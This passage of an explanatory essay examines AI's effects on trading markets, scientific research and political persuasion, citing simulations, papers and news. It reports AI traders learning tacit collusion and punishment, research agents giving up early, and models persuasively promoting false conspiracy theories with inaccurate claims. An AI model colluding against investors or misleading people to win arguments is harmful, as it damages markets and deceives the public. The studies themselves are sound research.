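Firms also compete in how heavily they trade on what they know. When they compete hard, they push prices close to what assets are worth, and their profits shrink. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) used simulations to study whether AI traders would keep competing this hard.

In the basic set-up, two AI traders know exactly what an asset is worth. They cannot communicate or see each other's orders. They trade with investors who ignore short-term news and buy more when the price is low, and with traders who buy and sell at random. A market maker sets the price after seeing the combined orders of the AI traders and the random traders. The asset is new in each round.

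The AI traders use Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error learning method. Each keeps a table of how profitable each order size has been in each situation. It usually picks the size with the best record but sometimes tries one at random, less often over time. The simulations ran until neither trader had changed its strategy for a million rounds, which took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds.

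A stripped-down version of the model shows what the traders have to gain by holding back. Suppose the asset is worth 12 more than its usual price, and each unit the AI traders buy raises the price by 1. If both buy *x* units, each earns

(12 − 2*x*)*x*.

If they compete, each buys 4 units. The price rises by 8, and each earns 4 per unit, or 16 in total. If each bought only 3, the price would rise by 6, and each would earn 18. But a trader that expects the other to buy 3 can earn 20.25 by buying 4.5, which leaves the other with 13.5. That temptation normally makes a cartel hard to keep together without an agreement.

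The AI traders in the simulation continued to hold back. In a market with little random trading, their profits were about three-quarters of the way from the competitive level to that of a perfect cartel, and about 10 percent higher than under competition. In the simple example, this corresponds to each trader buying 3.5 units and earning 17.5. The price then stops 5 short of the asset's value, rather than the 4 it would if they competed. Profits rise by less than a tenth while the pricing error rises by a quarter, so the extra profits can understate the damage to the market's information.

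When there was little random trading, a trader could tell from the last price whether someone had bought or sold heavily. The AI traders did not react to a small price movement. After a larger one, both traded heavily for about two rounds, which lost both of them money, and then held back again. The heavy trading works like a punishment for breaking an agreement, although the algorithms had only learned which orders earned the most after which prices. Dou and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the last price from the information the traders could use, and the collusion disappeared.

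When there was a lot of random trading, prices revealed too little for punishment to work, but the AI traders still held back because of a flaw in how they learned, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". A heavy order sometimes coincided with a burst of random buying and lost a lot of money. The trader then gave heavy orders a very low rating and rarely tried them again, so the rating stayed too low. When a lucky result made a rating too high, the trader repeated the order and soon corrected the rating. Both traders therefore became too cautious, and each profited from the other's caution. When the researchers forced one of them to trade heavily for a round, the other didn't react.

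In both kinds of market, prices contained less information and other people found it harder to trade. The collusion could be difficult to regulate, because regulators look for communication or shared intent under competition law, and the AI traders had neither. Limiting the traders' memory might prevent the punishments but make the excessive caution worse. Collusion generally weakened as the number of AI traders rose towards nine.

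Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that there can be no collusion without a secret agreement. That is a reasonable objection to the word, and it could matter in court. It matters less to investors, who get the same bad price whether or not the AI traders agreed on it.

A bigger doubt is that real markets may not resemble the simulation. Real traders don't know exactly what an asset is worth, and they don't face the same opponent under the same rules for millions of rounds. New firms can also enter when they see profits. Dou and colleagues call the work a proof of concept. It shows that AI traders can learn to hold back without anyone wanting them to, but not how often they do so in practice.

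### Many firms with similar models

A different danger arises when trading systems react in the same way to bad news. Suppose ten funds own shares in the same company, and each fund that sells lowers the share price by 2 percentage points. Bad news then lowers the price by 5 points. If every fund is set to sell after a 5-point fall, all ten sell, and the total fall is 25 points. If their limits are instead 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 points, only one fund sells, and the fall stops at 7 points. Each fund's rule may be sensible on its own, and the crash happens only because the rules are the same.

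The Bank of England warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) that more advanced AI could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike under stress. It also warned that a weakness in a widely used model could cause many banks to misjudge the same lending risks. But it saw benefits, including more accurate prices and better access to loans for small companies that deserve them.

Hall's speech gives a reason to expect AI systems to become alike. He thinks human traders differ partly because none of them can take in all the information, and this variety makes the market more resilient. Once firms agree on the best kind of model and can feed it nearly all the available data, they will have little reason to pay for a different one. Models can also be brittle. Image classifiers have mistaken a panda for a gibbon after changes to a photograph too small for a person to notice, and Hall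 asks whether a tiny change in prices could similarly switch a trading system from buying to selling. If many firms used the same model, their systems might all switch together.

People can cause such a crash without AI. In the 1990s, banks and funds hired mathematicians to look for the same kinds of mispricing, and many believed they had found free money. When Russia's financial crisis came in 1998, the hedge fund LTCM, which had Nobel laureates among its founders, nearly collapsed, and the Federal Reserve had to coordinate a rescue. Hall, who was a young trader then, says he has "seen this movie before". To show that AI makes finance more dangerous, researchers would have to show that AI systems herd more than the people they replace, not just that they can herd.

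The evidence on that is mixed. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a research bulletin from the European Central Bank, compared two kinds of AI in simulations. Q-learning agents coordinated closely but were prone to something like a bank run, in which everyone rushes to withdraw because others might. Large language models were less prone to runs, but their behavior was varied and unpredictable. The variety is reassuring, since variety stopped the fall at 7 points in the example of the ten funds, but the unpredictability would make it harder for a regulator to plan for a crisis. AI could also help firms tailor their strategies more closely, which would make them less likely to move as a herd, according to a Bank of England paper described in PYMNTS's *Bank of England Warns of Higher Market Volatility From AI-Driven Trading*.

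For now, the risk lies mostly in the future. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told a parliamentary committee in April 2026 that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole system, but that the risks could increase rapidly. In her *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, she says the Bank is working with other countries to simulate when AI traders would herd, and could explore building public policy goals into the traders' objectives. She adds that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across the G20 countries, published a report in October 2025 on monitoring AI adoption and the weaknesses it creates. In 2026 the Board is prioritizing sound practices for financial firms that use AI.

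Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* cites a survey in which 52 percent of finance firms already used AI agents. Many of those agents may do office work that can't affect a market. But the Bank of England's Sarah Breeden said that having a person check everything AI agents do was unlikely to be realistic. The Bank is also researching "kill switches" for AI traders, according to the OECD's *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026).

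A kill switch works well for one faulty system but less well for hundreds of systems that are each following sensible rules, because switching them all off would also remove most of the buyers. Human traders could once have stepped in, but if Hall is right about where investors' money goes, few will be left, and the market will be in much the same position as the island whose people no longer knew how to run their own fishery.

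Herding is only one way AI could cause a financial crisis. A bubble in AI shares, for example, could burst even if every trader were human. *Financial stability at risk from artificial intelligence* (Taaffe-Maguire, 2026) reports that the Bank's concerns in July included a possible stock market bubble, cyberattacks and the complicated debts of AI companies.

### Who pays

When AI is first to detect a failed harvest, the losers are mostly rival traders. Savers who have money with those traders may lose too, but they can move it to a fund that uses better tools. This is close to what the subgroup view predicts.

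The immediate loser in a speed race is the firm whose outdated price the winner trades on. But firms that offer to buy and sell expect this to keep happening, so they protect themselves by offering everyone slightly worse prices. Aquilina and colleagues estimate the cost at about 0.005 percent of the value traded, and say ordinary households "need not worry about it". Someone who moves £10,000 of savings into shares would lose about 50p. A fund that trades £1 billion of shares would lose about £50,000, which might reasonably matter to its managers.

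Collusion between AI traders would cost other investors more than competition between them. In the simulation with little random trading, each of the two AI traders earned about 54 on average, and the investors who ignored short-term news lost about 108. The AI traders would have earned about 49 each by competing, so collusion added about 10 to the investors' loss. In a market with much more random trading, the random traders bore 20 of the 108.

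Dou and colleagues say the inattentive investors could be amateurs who look for patterns in price charts, or institutions that hold assets until they mature. If a pension fund is among them, the money comes from savers who have never placed a trade, and it goes to whoever owns the AI traders. The ownership view fits this better than the subgroup view, although the amounts are too small to make most people poor.

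A crash can hurt people who have no savings. If banks run short of money and stop lending, a sound company may be unable to pay its staff, and a cleaner can lose her job because of trading systems that never competed with her. Taxpayers may have to rescue the banks. These losses would reach far beyond the traders whom AI had outperformed, some of whom might have found safer work by then. But even after a very bad crash, people may still be able to change how markets work. Britain, for example, set up Hall's committee in response to the 2008 crisis.

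## Science: what discoveries made by AI deliver, and to whom

Unlike a trader who beats the market, a scientist who finds a cure takes nothing from anyone, except perhaps a rival who was about to find it. Any number of people can use the discovery without using it up. Suppose an AI system discovers a drug worth 1 to each of a million patients, and a thousand researchers lose 500 each because nobody needs their projects any more. The patients gain 1,000,000 and the researchers lose 500,000, so the change easily passes the compensation test.

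That makes science look like the best case for the subgroup view, but only if the drug works and the patients keep most of that 1,000,000 instead of paying it to the patent owner.

### Seven hundred manuscripts

AI has come furthest in mathematics. In July 2025, the best system solved about 5 percent of FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version, then solved the only problem still unsolved by any AI. Epoch AI declared the test saturated, meaning too easy to measure further progress.

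On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts containing claimed solutions, full or partial, to problems nobody had solved. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a subscription service.

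OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts in less than a day, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. One contained a sign error, and the other two relied on it. The company revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*.

Those 17 manuscripts are about 2 percent of the total, but the share with errors could be much higher because nobody has checked every manuscript thoroughly. For about 42 percent of the main results, OpenAI has supplied versions in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), the mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to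 contain errors, possibly serious ones. He wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve, which would help outsiders judge what the model still can't do.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The next day, two organisations that work on Lean and its mathematics library endorsed the proof of the original conjecture, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

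### Research without an answer key

Mathematicians can use a proof checker to confirm that a proof is finished. Most research has no such check, so success in mathematics doesn't show that AI can run a whole research project. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it can, using two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The team gave each paper's central question to an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days to work on it, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate funds for experiments. The researchers who had written the papers then graded the results as if they were reviewing for the conference.

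The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering themselves, including repairing computers that kept crashing and running hundreds of experiments. But both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and inconclusive tests, and neither changed course much afterwards. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers kept telling the agents that their papers weren't good enough, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both stopped with more than half their model budget unspent.

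Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the submissions. They had also spent months answering the same questions in their own way, which may have made them grade more harshly. The researchers who ran the test include Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that AI is a normal technology. But a second AI model failed at one of the questions in much the same way, and the AI reviewers raised many of the same criticisms as the human ones. The test also showed that nearly all the collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had underestimated the agents, expecting them to get stuck on technical errors.

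In mid-2026, AI could do much of the work that senior researchers delegate, but it was poor at deciding what was worth doing and when to start over. If that lasts, the scientists most at risk are those who run other people's experiments.

### Proofs that nobody can explain

Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett warned in *Nature* in 2024 that AI could lead scientists to "produce more but understand less". In a clear example from mathematics, Alpöge released his proof as roughly 17 million lines of code and published no readable version, because the machine's draft ran to more than 250,000 pages. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that he warned his own account of them "might make zero sense". He intends to understand the argument and write it up properly, which fits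 Turing's prediction that people would be busy trying to work out what the machines meant.

OpenAI's manuscripts have the same problem. The number theorist Dongryul Kim says that one of them, a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, spared him some technical difficulties in his own work. But he told the Financial Times that he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof, according to a Russian-language report of his remarks, 72news.ru's *FT* (2026). Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a mathematician who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and said "it would have gone straight into the bin" if he had received it as a journal editor.

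People can benefit from things they don't understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone explained how it worked. Mathematicians have proved many theorems on the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis is true. If the new proof is correct, those theorems hold whether or not anyone can follow the proof.

But Lean confirms only that an argument establishes the statement at the top of the file, and a person has to judge whether that statement is the famous problem. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code for OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion, didn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code is probably right, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem may well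 be true, but for four weeks mathematicians had studied the paper believing that a computer had checked it.

Sciences other than mathematics have no equivalent of Lean, which checks proofs automatically. A trial can show that a drug helps its participants, but researchers who know how the drug works are more likely to foresee which other people it might harm. If only AI systems can follow the reasoning behind a discovery, people will also depend on AI to find the mistakes in it. This loss of collective control would affect patients as well as scientists.

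Mathematicians also want understanding for its own sake. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London told the Financial Times that mathematics had always been about building and understanding structures as well as proving results. She still called the Riemann proof in many ways a victory for human mathematics, since it relies on structures that people built. The Chilean mathematician Hector Pasten expects that a correct proof, once understood, will be "something like a Rosetta Stone" between branches of the subject, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Mathematicians may still reach that understanding by working from the machine's proof, in which case it has only been delayed. That will be harder if new results arrive faster than anyone can read them.

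### Whether scientists are crowding together

Scientists who use AI might also neglect questions that AI is bad at answering. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this in 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025. They trained a language model to identify which papers used AI, based on their titles and abstracts, and checked its results against the judgements of human experts. The model identified 310,957 papers, or 0.75 percent of the total.

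Another model turned each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. Hao and colleagues then drew batches of papers and found that the typical batch of AI papers was spread 4.63 percent less widely than the typical batch of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper also engaged with one another 22 percent less than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, which suggests that researchers were gathering around the same popular work without building on each other's. The most likely reason is that AI needs data, so researchers use it where data are plentiful.

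Individual scientists have good reason to use AI. Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used it published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. Some of the AI users may have been more productive even without it. The advantage remained when the researchers compared scientists with similar early careers, but they say they can't fully establish that AI caused it.

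The figure of 4.63 percent compares papers that use AI with papers that don't, not science before AI with science after it. Suppose a field has ten topics, with ten scientists on each, and every scientist publishes one paper a year. If the ten scientists on the topic with the most data adopt AI and triple their output, the field produces 120 papers instead of 100, and no topic loses research. If two scientists from each of the other nine topics also switch to that topic and triple their output, the field produces 156 papers (84 on that topic and 72 on the rest), but the other nine topics each lose a fifth of their research. All the AI papers are about one topic in both cases, so their narrower range doesn't show whether other topics have lost research.

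Later studies of science as a whole have found little sign of the second case. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the words and technical terms in 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025. Topics in physics and mathematics stayed about as varied after 2022 as before. Those in computer science had already been converging for years. Biomedical papers seemed to become much more alike after 2022, largely because journals had standardised their statements about licences and authors' roles. Most of the effect disappeared once Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 stock phrases.

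In *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026) followed 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedicine, and found that the share publishing in a field new to them rose from 30.4 percent in 2022 to 35.5 percent in 2025. Scientists whose prose showed more signs of AI entered new fields most often, but they already did so before ChatGPT existed, so Zheng and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the change.

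These findings are compatible. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) also finds that research using AI is confined to a few topics, but there may still be too little of it to narrow science as a whole. If it grows enough to do so, the people who lose will include those whose problems produce little data, such as patients with rare diseases. They could be worse off even if every AI discovery were correct and useful.

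### Knowledge that also helps attackers

Anyone can use a discovery, including people with bad intentions. Research on how a virus spreads may help someone make a vaccine or a weapon. Someone who finds a flaw in a program can fix it or use it to break in. An attack can also harm people who aren't scientists, so the view that only some people are threatened fails wherever this harm outweighs the benefits.

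A rare disaster can outweigh a steady benefit. Suppose, with invented figures, that a discovery saves 10,000 lives a year but also creates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 20 million people. The expected loss is 20,000 lives a year, twice as many as the discovery saves, but people could see only the benefits for decades.

A randomised trial reported by Hong and colleagues in 2026 offers some reassurance about AI. Beginners worked through a series of tasks in a biology laboratory, some with access to AI models from mid-2025 and others with only the internet. The AI group was not significantly more likely to complete the whole series, although it did somewhat better on most of the separate tasks. Laboratory work depends on manual skill and practice, which a chatbot can't supply. But the models have since improved, and the trial can't show how much they would help someone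 already trained.

Developers could keep the most dangerous discoveries secret, but then the public would lose the benefits and outside experts couldn't check the results. OpenAI has already withheld a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics underlying physics, while five physicists decide what to do with it. It is being withheld because it may be wrong, not because it is dangerous, but mathematicians complain that this kind of secrecy makes errors more likely. If a company withheld a discovery because it was dangerous, the public would have to trust the company about both the science and the danger.

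### The dispute over the enzymes

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI agents had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses. Its biologists had asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents spent 21 hours on the search and picked out 3,500 candidates, which the company narrowed to 20. One agent then found a repeating pattern next to the gene for an odd-looking enzyme, similar to the pattern in CRISPR, the microbial system that biologists adapted for editing genes. Nobody knows yet what the system does, and some outside scientists called the finding early and incremental.

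Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. They hadn't published their work, but they had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared their main findings with it. Mestre is concerned that Anthropic used this information to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier published work on the system. The Irish Times reported both accounts in *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

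Two groups searching similar DNA could easily find the same pattern, so Mestre and Anthropic may both be telling the truth. Outsiders can't inspect the training data to check. Either way, the Copenhagen group has lost much of the credit for four years of work, but patients have lost nothing. This fits the subgroup view well, at least as long as scientists keep working the same way.

Researchers may stop sharing promising ideas if others can use AI to solve their problems first. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem, Alpöge outside his job at Anthropic. They alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas, which OpenAI denies. Terence Tao, also a mathematician, wrote that even a rumour about someone's work can now set off a massive effort by AI to solve the problem first (quoted in Willison 2026). He thinks such secrecy would do "serious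 long-term damage" to mathematics. If biologists also stopped sharing ideas, cures would take longer to find, so the harm would eventually extend beyond the scientists AI had outpaced to patients and everyone else who depends on shared research.

### Mathematicians and their students

On 11 September 2026, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, often called the Nobel Prize of mathematics, signed a statement saying that AI companies harm mathematics and the people who do it by solving mathematical problems as benchmarks. Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか* notes that OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts less than a month later. The Association for Human Mathematics then asked mathematicians to stop working with the company. Others were delighted, including Michael Douglas of Harvard, who said the release began a new era.

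Some losses are personal. The Japanese physicist Hal Tasaki had worked on the Haldane conjecture for almost 40 years when two of the manuscripts claimed to settle it. Even Alpöge, who had dreamed since college of proving the Riemann hypothesis, wrote of losing "a principal guiding light" (Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*). But he also thought something far greater was beginning.

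A doctoral student usually needs a problem that is hard enough to be worth solving but can be solved in a few years. AI may now solve many such problems in an afternoon. Universities may then stop paying students to work on them, as Karlan expects with the protein shapes that AlphaFold predicts. If that happens, universities will eventually run out of people who can judge whether AI's answers are good.

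In the natural sciences, Hao and colleagues found an average of 1.99 junior scientists on each paper that used AI, compared with 2.89 on other papers. The number of senior scientists was also lower, but by much less. Smaller teams don't necessarily mean fewer jobs, since scientists who use AI also write more papers. Junior scientists who used AI could also expect to lead a project sooner, after 7.33 years compared with 8.70 for the rest. But most of these data come from before ChatGPT, when AI needed skilled people to run it, so the findings may not apply to students whose skills AI can replace.

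Access to AI could matter as much as talent. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, and Buckmaster and Alpöge estimate that the computing power cost around $15 million, far more than most mathematicians could spend on one question. Caraiani worries that AI companies' growing influence will increase inequality among scientists. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI promised 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models. When OpenAI released the 722 manuscripts, the model that wrote them was not available to the public.

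## Persuasion: what happens when AI argues better than people

People can check most of what AI does in finance and science against something besides their own opinion. If a drug doesn't work, for example, patients stay ill whatever they think of it. Persuasion is harder to check because it changes the opinion itself. Asking people is the obvious way to find out whether they would endorse an outcome, and so whether it serves human values, but if an AI system has talked them into it, their approval may show only that the system is persuasive.

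Suppose a town of 100 people is about to vote on a bypass, with 40 in favour and 60 against. A construction company uses an AI system that persuades half of the opponents to switch sides, so the bypass passes with 70 votes. If the farmers whose land it crosses had used the same system instead, it would have persuaded half of the supporters, and 80 people would have voted against. Either way, a survey the next day would find most of the town content with the decision, but that result would reflect who used the system rather than whether the town needed a bypass.

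Human persuaders such as politicians and advertisers raise the same problem, and people have long put up with them. They are tolerable partly because the other side can usually find someone about as good. So it matters how much better AI is than human persuaders, and who has it.

### Debate champions and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI with human persuaders, involving 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three experiments, a participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, then rated it again. Nobody told participants whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something other than politics.

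| Human persuaders | Number | Change in opinion compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to people. That is close to the rate in the bypass example.

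Go professionals played better once they could study a superhuman program, so the researchers gave 43 of the debaters a similar chance. The debaters had eight hours to practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they moved opinions by 9.7 points. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, and AI still moved opinions by 4.1 points more than they did.

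AI's lead seems to come mostly from speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while AI produced 294 words in less than a second. When researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. People can't learn to write as fast as AI, whereas Go players could learn better moves from a program.

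In the fourth experiment, participants talked to AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by about 21p and the canvassers by about 7p.

Most of the effect wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and the researchers detected no effect on a new donation.

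The set-up also favoured AI in some ways. Human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. Everyone was also talking to a stranger, in writing, and someone close to a voter, such as a sister, may still be more persuasive than a debate champion or a chatbot.

### Facts, errors and tailored arguments

An earlier and much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), looked at why some AI systems persuade better than others. It had 76,977 British adults talk with 19 models about 707 political issues. The researchers told the models to use one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values or presenting facts and evidence. Facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when a model was told only to be as persuasive as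 it could.

Fact-checks rated 81 percent of the models' claims as accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to rely on facts, the share of its claims rated accurate fell from 78 percent to 62 percent. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, and that nearly 30 percent of their claims would be inaccurate.

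The errors may be a by-product of saying so much. When the researchers told a model to make up evidence, it made more false claims but didn't persuade people any better.

Many people worry more about AI that knows them well enough to find their weak spots. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people hold ten-minute debates with either GPT-4 or another person. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that a participant would move towards its side were 81 percent higher than in a debate with a person who didn't have it. This means that when one of the two was more persuasive, it was GPT-4 about 64 percent of the time (1.81 / 2.81). Without the information, GPT-4 didn't clearly outperform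 people.

Tailoring may not be the reason for AI's success, as that result suggested. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported a calculation error in an *Author Correction*. The p-value for the direct comparison of GPT-4 with and without personal information is 0.07, not 0.04. That is above the usual cut-off of 0.05, so the difference could be due to chance. A larger study by Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring added less than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear benefit.

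This is somewhat reassuring, because a system that persuades people with evidence is closer to teaching them than one that exploits their loneliness, as long as the evidence is true.

### Conspiracy theories in both directions

Conspiracy theories make a useful test because one side is usually wrong. Costello and two colleagues reported in 2024 that conversations with AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested whether AI could also increase that belief. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a theory they were unsure about, and had a model argue for or against it.

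The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed. Participants' belief in a conspiracy theory fell by 12.1 points out of 100 when the model argued against the theory, and rose by 13.6 when it argued in favour. The ordinary GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories just as readily and about as effectively. One participant began 49 percent confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. That confidence rose to 99 percent after GPT-4o argued for the theory, then fell to 10 percent after another conversation in which GPT-4o corrected the false claims.

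People also gave better ratings to the model that misled them. In the first two experiments, they thought its arguments were stronger and said it told them more that they hadn't heard before. In the first experiment, their trust in AI also rose more than among people whom the model had steered away from the theory. One likely reason is that people had chosen theories they half believed, so the misleading model was agreeing with them. A company that chose between the two models by user ratings would have picked the one that misled people.

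Truth had some advantages. The model changed belief by 40 points or more in 16 percent of people when it argued against a theory, but in only 7 percent when it argued in favour. In the last experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory and said whether they would share it. After the model argued against the theory, the share who would post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points. Arguing in favour had little effect on what people would post, even when it changed what they believed. They may have been more careful about what they told others than about what they believed.

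### Better tests than approval

Since approval is so easy to change, we might judge persuasion by whether it serves the values people held beforehand, which are different from their opinions. A woman who wants fewer road deaths may oppose a bypass because she thinks it would cause more. If an AI shows her reliable figures showing otherwise, it changes her opinion but still serves her wish for fewer deaths.

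Persuasion can also get people to act on views they already hold. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI ask people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Their two experiments involved 14,779 people. In the second, talking to AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so by the test of prior values it looks fairly harmless. (The conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, so a survey of opinions can miss much of what persuasion does.)

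But the test of prior values gives the wrong answer when somebody's values improve. A man brought up to believe that women shouldn't vote may change his mind after hearing a good argument, and few people would say he had been wronged. His earlier values may also have come from persuasion. Hershock (2020), in *Ethics and the Risks of Intelligent Technology*, argues that systems which predict and satisfy our desires also use up the attention we need to ask whether those desires are worth having. Someone who grew up with such systems might have no uninfluenced values to go back to.

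Accuracy is easier to check. In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it promoted a conspiracy theory, belief rose by 4.6 points instead of 11.9, partly because in about 15 percent of those conversations it didn't really argue for the theory. When it argued against a theory, it was nearly as persuasive as before. But it still increased people's belief in theories that were usually false. It could mislead people without lying, by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context. Accuracy also can't settle every dispute, such as whether a quieter high street is worth the loss of a farm.

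The people being persuaded are also poor judges of accuracy. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and how much participants thought the persuader had made things up. Someone else therefore has to check the claims, and in these studies other AI systems did most of the checking.

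We could also ask whether people would accept the method of persuasion if they knew about it. Telling them that they are talking to a machine doesn't seem to be enough to put them off. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, conclude that chatbots work even though people see them as AI, and Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that they also work on people who think they are human. An agenda may bother people more. According to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people are harder to persuade when they think the model is politically biased.

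But a message can move people without their consent. People who know how advertising works still buy things because of it. It would be better to ask for people's consent before the conversation, when the system hasn't had a chance to influence the answer. Residents of the town might be happy to talk to an AI system about the bypass, but object to one that argues for whoever pays.

Approval also counts for more if it survives hearing the other side. In the first conspiracy experiment, the model talked people into a theory, and a second conversation then corrected the false claims. Their belief in the theory ended up 5.8 points below where it started. In the last experiment, the effect of arguing against a theory persisted after corrections. Checking whether persuasion survives correction therefore looks like a good way to tell the two kinds of persuasion apart. However, AI also delivered the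 corrections, and the drop below the starting point suggests that it was persuading people again as well as correcting the false claims.

If the company and the farmers had equally good systems, and residents listened to both, the vote would depend much less on which system each side used. But in ordinary life, many people would listen to neither.

### Getting people to listen

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) distinguish between receiving a message and accepting it, because a campaign has to get voters' attention before it can persuade them, while participants in a paid survey have already agreed to sit through the argument.

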